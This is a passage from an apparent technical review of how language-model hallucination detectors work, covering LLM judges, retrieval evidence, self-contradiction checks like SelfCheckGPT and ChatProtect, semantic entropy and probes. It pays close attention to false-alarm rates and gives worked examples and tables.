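Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how judges treat true recent claims, in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They asked GPT-4o-mini to rate 40 true claims and 240 machine-written false ones about events after its training data ended in October 2023. The model saw no evidence and answered in the role of simulated US adults. On a believability scale from 1 to 7, the true claims averaged 4.03 and the false ones 3.25. Because the true claims'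 average was almost exactly the midpoint of the scale, a threshold there would probably flag many of them. The averages do not give a false-alarm rate, and a judge that was not playing a role might rate the claims differently.

Telling a judge to look for warning signs can also make it rate true claims lower, unless the instructions guard against this. Guo and colleagues briefed the models on persuasion techniques common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the briefing lowered the average rating of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 but did not lower that of false claims. The model distinguished true from false claims better when the briefing also included a reminder that a persuasive technique does not make a claim false. With the same reminder, GPT-4o-mini's average rating of true claims rose to 4.69.

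Studies disagree on whether overall accuracy is lower for recent claims. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70% on claims from before 2024 to 49% on a later set. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o without retrieval on 61,514 fact-checked claims, and its accuracy rose from 73% on claims from before its training cutoff to 80% on later ones. They suggest that the model may judge by wording and plausibility, and that some later claims concern earlier events. OpenAI may also have trained it further after the official cutoff.

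These accuracy figures combine true and false claims, so neither result shows how the rate of false alarms changes. If most of the newer claims were false, a judge that tended to label new claims false could become more accurate overall while flagging more true claims. GPT-4o also gave no verdict on 43% of the claims in Saju and colleagues' test. A detector that treated "no verdict" as a sign of falsehood would flag all of those claims, including the true ones.

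### How much does better evidence help?

Usmanova and colleagues had two versions of Llama 3.1 judge claims, first with documents from a search and then with evidence that human annotators chose. The annotators' evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. The researchers conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck in automated fact-checking.

That figure probably overstates what a perfect search would achieve. In AVeriTeC, the annotators' evidence consists of questions and answers, and Pavlíček and colleagues point out that the annotators wrote the answers with the verdict in mind. A web page containing the same facts would be harder to interpret. The figure also combines the gains from fewer false alarms and fewer misses.

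Poor evidence can make a detector less accurate than no evidence. On ClimateCheck, adding search results to the claim lowered the smaller Llama model's accuracy by 24 points and the larger model's by 19. On AVeriTeC, search results raised accuracy by 22 points for the smaller model and 7 for the larger. Part of the loss on ClimateCheck may reflect the dataset, because the wording of its claims often reveals the label. An operator who adds search to a detector should still test whether it helps on the kind of claim the service receives.

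Some apparent errors may be faults in the reference labels. Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models review 40 errors from the four datasets, and both models attributed 38% of them to a mistaken or debatable label. The two models agreed only moderately, so the share is uncertain.

### Would stronger models and more searching remove the problem?

One could object that these tests used weak judges and simple searches. Usmanova and colleagues repeated their comparison on small samples from two datasets using Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable commercial model, and let it request a second search when it was unsure.

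| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | Accuracy on AVeriTeC (63 claims) | Accuracy on ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| One search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| A second search if needed | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Annotators' evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

The stronger model did well on AVeriTeC with the annotators' evidence, but its accuracy fell by 49 points when it had only the results of one search. A likely reason is the instruction to answer "not enough information" when the evidence was insufficient. A model that follows this instruction will abstain often if the search is poor, and the test counts those abstentions as errors whenever the label is true or false. The 81% score without any evidence may partly reflect memorization, since the claims come from published fact-checks that could be in the model's training data.

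A second search recovered about 10 of the 49 points on AVeriTeC. On ClimateCheck, the model gave two fewer correct verdicts out of 55 after the second search, a difference too small to mean much. Even with the annotators' evidence, the model's verdicts differed from 13% of the labels on AVeriTeC and 29% on ClimateCheck.

Larger judge models did not reliably abstain less. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical evidence for the 215 claims labelled true or false. The number of claims a model left as "not enough information" ranged from 17 to 82. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model had the fewest, while the Qwen models with 27 and 122 billion parameters had 37 and 28. For 26 of the claims, at least seven of the ten models reached no decision, so a vote among the models would not have settled them. The researchers did not check whether the evidence was complete, so some of the abstentions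 may have been justified.

Pavlíček and colleagues also tested more elaborate searches, all run by the 9-billion-parameter model. The most flexible was an agent that chose its own queries and used eight to eleven model calls per claim in the full collections, against about one for a single search. It scored 4 points higher than the single search on FEVER, 5 lower on FEVER 2.0 and 6 higher on AVeriTeC, but chance could explain each difference. On 714 new Wikipedia claims it scored 1.5 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.2 to +2.1. The agent searched more but gave the judge the complete evidence for fewer claims. A simpler method, which asked the model whether the evidence was sufficient and searched again if not, gained 1 to 4 points in one rerun.

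These results suggest that more searching alone is not enough, but a strong model with a good search engine might still do better. Pavlíček and colleagues used a small model to control the search, and Usmanova and colleagues gave Opus a basic keyword search. Both searched fixed collections instead of the live web. OpenAI reports that its web-using grader found more real errors than human checkers did, which suggests that a better combination is possible, but it did not publish the grader's false-alarm rate.

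## What does a model's self-contradiction show about falsehood?

A detector can also work without outside evidence, by comparing a model's statements with one another. If a model says in one answer that the Eiffel Tower is 324 metres tall and in another that it is 330, the detector can tell that at least one figure is wrong without knowing the true height, provided both refer to the same day and the same measure. A genuine contradiction proves that the model has stated something false, but not that the answer under review is false. Many apparent contradictions are not genuine.

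### The logic of a contradiction

*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) explains Aristotle's rule that a thing cannot both have and lack a property at the same time and in the same respect. If one statement gives the tower's height as 330 metres and another denies it, exactly one of them is false. If the two statements give different heights, at most one is true and both may be false. In *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write twice about the birth of the computer scientist William T. Freeman. It gave 15 August 1955 the first time and 1960 the second. His Wikipedia page gives 1957.

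A flag, however, applies to one particular answer. Suppose a model correctly tells a user that the tower is 330 metres tall, and a detector then repeats the question and gets "324 metres". The two answers contradict each other, but flagging the user's answer is a false alarm. Even a detector that recognized contradictions perfectly would raise false alarms of this kind.

Agreement proves even less, because false statements can be consistent with one another. A model that learned the tower's height from an old page may answer "324 metres" every time. Training does not reliably remove such errors. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) found that models trained on a mixture of correct and false material generally failed to filter out the falsehoods when they followed a single coherent rule.

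### Within an answer, across answers and across a conversation

A contradiction shows different things about an answer depending on where the two statements come from. If both are in the same answer, that answer contains an error, whichever statement is false. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) describes such a check for a mental-health chatbot. A language model extracts 5 to 15 factual statements from a response and looks for pairs that contradict each other.

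If the second statement comes from a repeated answer, the error may be in that answer, which the user has never seen. Comparing the two answers can reveal uncertainty in the model even when the first answer is coherent.

When a model contradicts itself in a conversation, the user may have prompted the change. In *Stop Listening to Me!*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in conversations about clinical questions. Models that had at first declined to choose an answer later accepted correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate. This suggests that a model's later position is not a reliable guide to the truth, although moving from no answer to an answer is not a contradiction.

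Contradictions across a conversation can also be subtle. *RankJudge* (2026), a system that generates test conversations, has a model change "primary factor" to "one of several factors" a few turns later. A detector sensitive enough to catch that change may also flag harmless rewording.

### How a detector compares two statements

Most detectors compare two statements to check whether both can be true. Some use an entailment model, a classifier trained to determine whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Others prompt a general language model to make the comparison.

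Models differ greatly in how well they detect contradictions. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models 380 sets of contradictory statements about the positions of fictional places. GPT-4o detected the contradiction in 15% of the sets, while o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, detected it in 99%. Every set was contradictory, so the test does not measure how often either model would wrongly flag a consistent set.

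Asking a model to reconsider its verdict can reduce false alarms but also make it miss more contradictions. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 90B criticize its own verdicts on whether documents contradicted themselves. It then flagged far fewer consistent documents but also caught far fewer inconsistent ones. The researchers add that a correct flag is of little use if it points to the wrong sentences, because the user cannot verify it.

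### Compatible statements that look contradictory

Detectors over-report contradictions because short statements often leave out the details that make them compatible. The Eiffel Tower's height provides an example of each common cause.

| Cause | First statement | Second statement | How they fit together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | It was 324 metres tall. | It is 330 metres tall. | A new antenna raised it in 2022. |
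| Scope | It is 330 metres tall. | It is 300 metres tall. | Only the first figure includes antennas. |
| Definition | Its top is at 300 metres. | Its top is at 276 metres. | One means the architectural top, the other the highest occupied floor. |
| Rounding | It is about 325 metres tall. | It is 324 metres tall. | The first figure is approximate. |
| Reported view | A trivia site gives 324 metres. | It is 330 metres tall. | The first statement is about the site. |
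| Open correction | It is 324 metres tall. | That figure is out of date. It is 330 metres. | The model has withdrawn the first figure. |

A stricter definition of contradiction excludes these cases. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) requires the two claims to concern the same object and use the same conditions, time and measurement convention. The claims must also be impossible to reconcile, and the response must still present both as valid. *AbductionBench* (2026) instructs its judge not to count a contradiction that the model later acknowledges or corrects, or a later step that only adds detail.

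Such instructions help only if the judge can see the missing details, which splitting an answer into short claims can remove.

### How the number of pairs multiplies errors

A detector that compares every pair of statements in an answer with n statements has to check n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten statements give 45 pairs, and twenty give 190. The table shows the chance of at least one false alarm in a fully consistent answer, assuming the detector's mistakes on different pairs are independent.

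| Statements | Pairs | Detector wrongly flags 1% of compatible pairs | Detector wrongly flags 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 8 | 28 | 25% | 3% |
| 15 | 105 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 190 | 85% | 17% |

To keep the chance of any false flag at 5% for twenty statements, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 3,700 compatible pairs. As with flags on single claims, the chance is lower if mistakes cluster, for example around one statement whose date was left out.

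Genuine contradictions are also rare among all possible pairs of statements. Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, built a collection of paired texts on the same subject, such as two news articles or two reviews of a paper. Each text has roughly 30 clauses, so pairing every clause in one with every clause in the other gives almost 900 pairs. On average, only about two of these conflict, or about one in 400. At that rate, a detector that caught 80% of conflicts and wrongly flagged 1% of compatible pairs would have a precision of only 17%. A single model's answer probably contains even fewer conflicts, since these texts had different authors and the collection leaves out pairs of texts with no conflict.

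A detector can avoid checking every pair of sentences by asking a model to read everything and list the contradictions, but this task is harder. The best of the 14 models that Hossain and Karmaker tested reached an F1 of only 49% at finding conflicts. Models did much better when they were given the two sentences and only had to classify them.

Several models can agree that there is a conflict and still be wrong. Hossain and Karmaker's collection includes only conflicts that passed a majority vote of three models, and human annotators confirmed 83% of those they checked. In a separate check by one annotator, precision was above 90%.

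### How Mündler and colleagues triggered contradictions

Mündler and colleagues avoided most of the pairs by comparing only two versions of the same sentence. Their study established self-contradiction as a way of detecting false statements, and their tool, ChatProtect, is based on it. The method has four steps:

1. A model writes a short encyclopaedic description of a person, place or other subject.
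2. A small program reduces each sentence to a subject, a relation and an object, such as "He; was born; 1955".
3. The model receives the preceding text and the same triple with the object left blank, and writes a new sentence to fill the gap.
4. A second model, which may be the same one, explains whether the two sentences contradict each other and then answers yes or no.

The blank keeps the new sentence on the same subject but lets the model give a different fact. With this prompt, ChatGPT produced contradictions in 17.7% of sentences. When the researchers instead asked it to continue the text, the figure was 5.1%, because the new sentence was often about something else. When they asked it to rephrase the original sentence, the figure was 0.2%.

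In the main test, four models wrote a total of 360 descriptions of 30 subjects. Contradictions appeared in 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences and in up to 22.9% of the other models'. With ChatGPT as the judge, detection reached an F1 of about 80%, and precision ranged from 73% to 84% depending on which model wrote the text. With GPT-4 as the judge of ChatGPT's text, precision was 91%.

The researchers also tried the method on 1,500 short factual questions from the PopQA dataset. In half the runs, the model and the judge also received retrieved text.

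| Model answering | Retrieved text | Answers flagged as contradictory | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No | 18.2% | 83.2% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 12.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | No | 38.0% | 79.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | Yes | 21.5% | 74.2% |

In 16% to 26% of the flagged pairs, the two sentences did not contradict each other. The annotators read only the flagged pairs, so the question-answering test gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

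These precision figures also depend on how often the models contradicted themselves. For ChatGPT's descriptions, the published figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 3% of sentences without a contradiction, if each sentence counts as one pair. If a newer model contradicted itself in 3% of its sentences instead of 17.7%, the same detector's precision would fall from 84% to a little over 40%.

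Precision here means the share of flags that found a contradiction, but an early warning has to show whether the original sentence was false. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, the annotators labelled both sentences non-factual. In the other 36.9%, one sentence was correct. If that was the original sentence, the flag correctly identified a contradiction but was a false alarm about the answer.

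The 63.1% may be too high, because the annotators labelled a sentence non-factual if they could find no text online to support it. They could not verify 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions online. Mündler and colleagues present this as an advantage of their method, since a detector that relies on retrieved evidence would probably have missed these errors. The method does help show that a model is unreliable on a subject, but a reviewer deciding whether a particular sentence is false would often have to mark it as unknown.

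### SelfCheckGPT step by step

A few months earlier, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had proposed comparing an answer with many others to the same prompt. Their method gives each sentence a score:

1. The model answers the prompt once, with its settings chosen to produce a highly likely answer.
2. It answers the same prompt 20 more times, with settings that let the answers vary.
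3. A checker compares each sentence of the first answer with each of the 20 new answers.
4. The average of the 20 results is the sentence's score, where 0 means consistent and 1 means inconsistent.

In the most accurate version, a language model decides whether each new answer supports the sentence being checked. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is the average. Suppose the first answer correctly gives the Eiffel Tower's height as 330 metres. Of the 20 new answers, 12 agree, 5 give 324 metres and 3 give 300. The score is 8/20, or 0.4, so a threshold of 0.3 would produce a false alarm. If the first answer and all 20 new answers had given 324 metres, the score would have been 0 and the detector would have missed the error.

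This version counts missing support as inconsistency, even when nothing conflicts. If an answer correctly adds that the new antenna was six metres tall and none of the other 20 answers mentions it, the sentence can score 1. True details that a model rarely includes can therefore cause false alarms.

A cheaper version uses an entailment model, which produces one raw score for contradiction, c, and another for entailment, e. The result for each comparison is

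P(contradiction) = exp(c) / (exp(c) + exp(e))

The formula leaves out the third possibility, that the texts neither agree nor conflict. If a new answer does not mention the fact, c and e may both be low, but the formula still divides all the probability between agreement and conflict. With c at −1 and e at −2, the result is 73% although neither score is high.

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 1,908 sentences from biographies and other articles that GPT-3 had written in the style of Wikipedia. The language-model version scored 93.4% on precision averaged over all detection rates. But 73% of the sentences contained an error, so flagging sentences at random would have scored 73.0%. In a harder test, the detector had to find only seriously wrong sentences, and the researchers left out passages that were entirely invented. It scored 53.2%, compared with 29.7% for random flagging. Both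 scores are well above chance, but we can infer little from the 93.4% about how the detector would perform in a service where most sentences are correct.

SelfCheckGPT is still a common baseline. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses a simple version of it that counts how often the same words recur.

### Errors that a model repeats

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures how often comparing a model's answers misses an error because the model repeats it. The paper calls an error self-consistent if the first answer and 15 further samples all give the same wrong answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

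The researchers then tested semantic entropy, a measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 when the false answers varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54, about chance or worse, when they were self-consistent. This drop is almost inevitable, because an error that never varies gets the lowest possible score, while some correct answers vary a little and score higher. Lowering the threshold to detect these errors mainly adds false alarms.

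If larger models make fewer errors that vary between answers, a detector that relies on disagreement will catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. It can still raise false alarms when compatible answers differ in date or scope.

A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Adding information from a second model's internal states improved detection of these errors in every test. Comparing two models' answers would also expose many of them, but a disagreement would not show which model was wrong.

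### Contradictions within Wikipedia

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, applied a semi-manual method to human-written text. Their system, CLAIRE, takes a single fact from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopaedia for contradictions. It can look up the difference between similarly named people or explain a technical term, and it scores the fact from 0 to 1. People then read the evidence and decide whether there is a contradiction.

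In a random sample of 700 facts from the English Wikipedia, CLAIRE flagged 44 as contradicting another fact, and people confirmed 23 of them. From this, Semnani and colleagues estimate that at least 3.3% of facts in the English Wikipedia contradict another, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. The true rate may be higher because nobody searched for contradictions that CLAIRE had missed. The other 21 flags, 48% of the total, were false alarms. If CLAIRE missed few contradictions, it wrongly flagged only about 3% of consistent facts, but the share of false alarms was high because real contradictions were about as rare as these errors.

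CLAIRE raised false alarms far more often on harder material. The researchers built a dataset, WikiCollide, from facts that a simpler detector had already marked as suspicious, and people labelled 331 of its 955 facts inconsistent. CLAIRE's AUROC on the test half was 0.75, the best of the systems compared. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that it caught about 86% of the inconsistent facts in each half, but wrongly flagged about 27% of the consistent facts in one half and 42% in the other.

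Many of these false alarms had the same causes as the Eiffel Tower examples. CLAIRE flagged acceptable rounding, compared facts from different periods, and treated people's beliefs as facts. It also flagged a Japanese album title and its English translation as a conflict. All the systems treated different people with the same name as one person. In one example from the dataset, the claim that Jonathan Browning was born in 1859 seems to contradict an article about his father, a gunsmith of the same name born in 1805.

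People find these cases difficult too. The 17 paid annotators all had graduate degrees and had passed a qualification test, yet they spent an average of 6.5 minutes on each fact. Some decisions, such as whether a population of "4.8 million" contradicts "5 million", depended on convention, so the researchers wrote rules for them.

CLAIRE still helped its users. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes checking one article with it and 30 minutes checking another with any other tools they liked. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE, although false alarms were among their main complaints.

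The study also shows that a detector can flag a claim because the source it checks against contradicts itself. FEVEROUS is a set of claims used to test fact-checking systems against Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues found that 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported in FEVEROUS contradict something else in Wikipedia, so the verdict on those claims depends on which article the system retrieves.

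## Why does a model's uncertainty flag correct answers?

SelfCheckGPT treats disagreement between a model's answers as a warning sign. Other detectors estimate the model's uncertainty from the probabilities it gives to words, from how much its repeated answers differ in meaning, or from the numbers inside the model. These detectors can flag correct answers because a model may be uncertain about something other than the fact. Asked how tall the Eiffel Tower is, it may split its probability between "330 metres" and "It's 330 metres tall" because it is uncertain about wording. If it splits its probability between 330 metres with antennas and 300 without them, it is uncertain about which correct answer to give. It is uncertain about the fact only if it splits its probability between conflicting answers, such as 330 and 324 metres for the tower's current height to the tip.

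### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The simplest uncertainty score is the negative logarithm of the probability of the token that appears, given the tokens before it:

scoreᵢ = −ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A token with a probability of 90% scores 0.11, and one with a probability of 10% scores 2.30. A second score is the entropy of the whole distribution at that position, summed over every token v in the vocabulary:

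Hᵢ = −Σ p(v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ln p(v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

This is high when many tokens are about equally likely, whichever one the model picks. A detector can average either score over a name, a date or a whole claim.

Both scores rise when there are several correct ways to continue. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) includes a biography of the actress Taral Hicks, which correctly says that she appeared in "A Bronx Tale", "Just Cause" and "Belly". The films could be listed in any order. If the model gives each title a one-third chance of coming first, the first title scores ln 3, or 1.10, although all three are correct. A false title that the model gives a 90% chance scores only 0.11.

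In longer answers, these scores may be almost useless for telling whether a claim is true. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested them on claims from Llama 3 8B's answers to 200 LongFact questions, using Google Search to label each claim. Neither token probability nor entropy reliably beat guessing. Results were similar whether the researchers averaged over all tokens, used only the most uncertain ones, or used only those in names and other entities. They attribute this to the scores measuring confidence in a particular sequence of words, when the same fact can be put in many ways.

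### Which correct details do token scores flag?

Yeh and colleagues tested token scores on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They divided the text into 18,785 "entities", short units that average 1.63 words and include ordinary words as well as names and dates. About 15% were false. The labels came from FActScore's comparison with Wikipedia, and the researchers corrected some of them after searching Google.

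An earlier version of the paper, *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (2025), gives precision and detection rates for five scores, each at the threshold with the best F1. The false-alarm rates below follow from those figures and the 15% prevalence.

| Score | What it measures | Precision | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Probability of the token that appears | 18% | 74% | About 60% |
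| Entropy | Spread of probability over all tokens | 17% | 86% | About 74% |
| CCP | Whether likely alternatives agree with or contradict the token | 15% | 100% | About 100% |
| SAR | Likelihood, weighted by the token's effect on the sentence's meaning | 26% | 51% | About 26% |
| Focus | Uncertainty of keywords, plus uncertainty carried over from earlier tokens | 38% | 66% | About 19% |

CCP did no better than flagging every entity, and likelihood and entropy were only slightly more precise. Even with Focus, the best of the five, 62% of the flags were wrong. If only 4.5% of items were false and Focus kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, 86% of its flags would be wrong. All five scores also had an F1 of only around 0.2 on biographies in which fewer than 10% of the entities were false.

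Names were a common source of false alarms. Focus flagged "American" and "A Bronx Tale", although both were correct. It ignores words such as "is" and "to", which lowers its overall false-alarm rate to the 19% in the table, so its rate is higher for names and titles, the details a reviewer most needs to check.

False alarms also occurred at the start of sentences. Likelihood gave high uncertainty to "Fernandinho began" in a footballer's biography, probably because a sentence can start in many ways. Only 9% of the first six words in a sentence were false, compared with 36% of the last six, yet the models were less confident at the start. Focus partly corrects for this by carrying uncertainty forward from earlier words, which helps it catch errors late in a sentence but also raises more false alarms on correct details there.

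An important limitation of the study is that the models computing the scores had not written the biographies. The figures in the table show how unlikely ChatGPT's text was under Llama 3 8B's probabilities, and ChatGPT's own probabilities might have worked better. Yeh and colleagues tried 17 models and found that the choice of score mattered more than the choice of model, but ChatGPT was not among the 17.

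### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy removes most of the uncertainty about wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in *Nature*, made the method widely known. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the same question several times, with settings that let the answers vary. The main experiments used ten answers.
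2. A second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question.
3. The detector works out the probability of each group and then the entropy of the groups.

The main version adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in each group. A simpler version, which performed about as well, uses the share of answers in each group. If a share pₖ of the answers falls in group k, the entropy is

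H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

With natural logarithms, the score ranges from 0 nats if all ten answers mean the same thing to ln 10, or 2.30 nats, if they all mean different things.

Suppose a user asks, "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" Four of the ten answers give 330 metres, three give 300 and three give 276. All of them are correct, because each uses a different definition of height. The entropy is

H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 1.09 nats

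Another user asks for the current height to the tip, and the model answers "324 metres" all ten times. The answers form one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. A detector with its threshold at 0.5 flags the correct answers and passes this false one. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because 0 is the lowest possible score.

The next table compares semantic entropy with the entropy of the exact wordings. In every row except the first, we assume that the model always words the same figure the same way.

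| Ten answers | What the model is uncertain about | Entropy of exact wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "330 metres" in ten different wordings | Wording | 2.30 | 0 |
| 330 metres (4), 300 metres (3), 276 metres (3), with no definition of height given | Which right answer to give | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 330 metres (4), 324 metres (3), 312 metres (3), as the height to the tip today | The fact | 1.09 | 1.09 |
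| "324 metres" ten times, as the height to the tip today | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Semantic entropy fixes the first case but gives the next two the same score. In the third row, the model is uncertain about the fact, but flagging the correct answer "330 metres" is still a false alarm.

Descriptions of the method often overlook this problem. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) calls semantic uncertainty suitable for tasks with several valid answers and interprets a high score as wavering between incompatible answers. Semantic uncertainty is suitable if the valid answers are paraphrases, but the three heights are compatible despite having different meanings. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of answers, which gives the three-heights example a score of 0.47 on a scale from 0 to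 1. It also treats low entropy as a sign of factual grounding, although "324 metres" repeated ten times would score 0.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, including TriviaQA and real Google queries. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are now several generations old. They also withheld the source passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few errors to study when given the passages.

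The grouping step can cause false alarms of its own. Asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B correctly answered 1 October 1998. Some of its further answers gave the full date and others gave only the year. The year alone doesn't imply the full date, so the detector put the two kinds of answer in separate groups and flagged the correct answer.

When a long answer is checked claim by claim, the uncertainty may come from the questions used to check it. Farquhar and colleagues split a biography into claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of the new answers. If a claim correctly gives the Eiffel Tower's height to the tip but the question asks only for "the height", the new answers may vary because the question doesn't specify which height it means.

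Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. They say it does not cover errors the model makes consistently. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all the sampled answers had the same meaning, they were wrong nearly half the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found an AUROC of only 0.58. False answers had slightly higher average entropy than correct ones (0.115 versus 0.060), but the difference was too small to separate them reliably.

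### Probes and other trained detectors

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from these numbers whether an answer is false. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability:

P(false) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, and training on labelled answers sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe doesn't need repeated answers, so it can in principle detect an error the model makes every time. On TruthfulQA, the probes in *The Confidence Manifold* had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.92, although quirks of the benchmark may explain part of this performance.

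A probe can also flag a correct answer as false because it is unfamiliar. The probe learns which activations accompanied errors in its training examples, but the same activations may accompany correct answers to new questions. Farquhar and colleagues trained such a probe on the model's last layer. Its average AUROC was 0.687, about 0.10 lower than that of semantic entropy, and it did worse when the training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no labelled answers.

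Qin and colleagues compared several approaches on 2,711 labelled claims from LongFact answers. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of correct claims that the detector does not flag.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model for the probability that the claim is correct | 53.4% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 69.1% |
| Asking the model "true or false" | 69.9% |
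| Probe | 74.4% |
| Further training on labelled claims, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged | 76.1% |
| The same, with explanations and a question-answering task added | 79.6% |

Training helped, but the best result, 79.6%, still implies many false alarms. If the detector did equally well on true and false claims, its false-alarm rate would be about 20%. With 4.5% of claims false, only about 16% of its flags would be right. The test set contained only about 270 claims, so small differences between methods are unreliable. The labels came from web searches. If a search missed the evidence for a true claim and the claim was labelled false, the detector would learn to flag similar claims.

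### Repeated errors and a 30% false-alarm limit

Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, measured how much harder it is to detect errors that a model repeats. They asked four models questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA, asking each question three times. They counted a question as an error if none of the three answers contained the reference answer. They called the error "repeated" if at least two of the answers agreed, and "varying" otherwise.

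Disagreement between answers separated varying errors from correct answers well, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.96. For repeated errors, AUROCs were 0.34 to 0.55, around chance or worse. Darshan and colleagues point out that much of this difference follows from how they defined the two groups. When they kept the same groups but scored answers by how much their full text varied, AUROC was still 0.08 to 0.29 higher for varying errors than for repeated ones.

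Two of the four models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, write from left to right like most chatbots. Repeated errors made up 59% to 77% of their errors when the researchers compared answers by their words. The share was 23% to 56% under a stricter test that required two answers to imply each other. The measured share therefore depends heavily on the rule for deciding that two answers agree.

The researchers also trained a detector that combines 36 measurements, including features of the question and agreement between answers. They tested it only on LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which starts with blanks and fills them in over many steps (128 here) instead of writing from left to right. Some of the measurements record when each word becomes fixed. With the threshold set to allow a false-alarm rate of up to 30%, the detector caught 66% of the errors on TriviaQA, 69% on HotpotQA and 88% on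 PopQA.

| Dataset | Repeated errors caught | Varying errors caught | Questions counted as errors | Precision in the test | Precision if 4.5% were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 58% | 92% | 50% | 69% | 9% |
| HotpotQA | 63% | 85% | 72% | 86% | 10% |
| PopQA | 84% | 94% | 62% | 83% | 12% |

The precision columns assume a 30% false-alarm rate. At that rate, a service with 45 false answers in 1,000 would get about 287 false alarms along with 30 to 40 detected errors. The detector can catch most repeated errors, but few operators could review that many flags. Its results also may not apply to ordinary chatbots, because they write from left to right and have no such filling-in process to measure.

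Simple confidence was useless on LLaDA. Its average confidence on TriviaQA was 0.951 for correct answers and 0.950 for wrong ones.

Some of the false alarms may also come from how the study labelled questions. The study counted a question as correct if at least one of the three answers was right, so a flag on a question with two wrong answers counted as a false alarm. Conversely, it counted a repeated error when Llama replied three times that it could not determine the religion of St George's Cathedral because several cathedrals have that name. The reference answer was "Greek Orthodox".

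### Can a detector learn from correct statements alone?

All the trained detectors above learned from examples of errors as well as correct answers. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove that correct examples alone are not enough in general. In their mathematical model, the truth is a set K of statements, and the detector knows only that K is one of a list of candidate sets. G is the set of everything the language model can output. At each step, the detector sees one more true statement and can check whether particular statements belong to a candidate set or to G. It then guesses whether G contains anything outside K. It succeeds if all its guesses are right from some step onwards, whichever candidate set K is and whatever order the examples come in.

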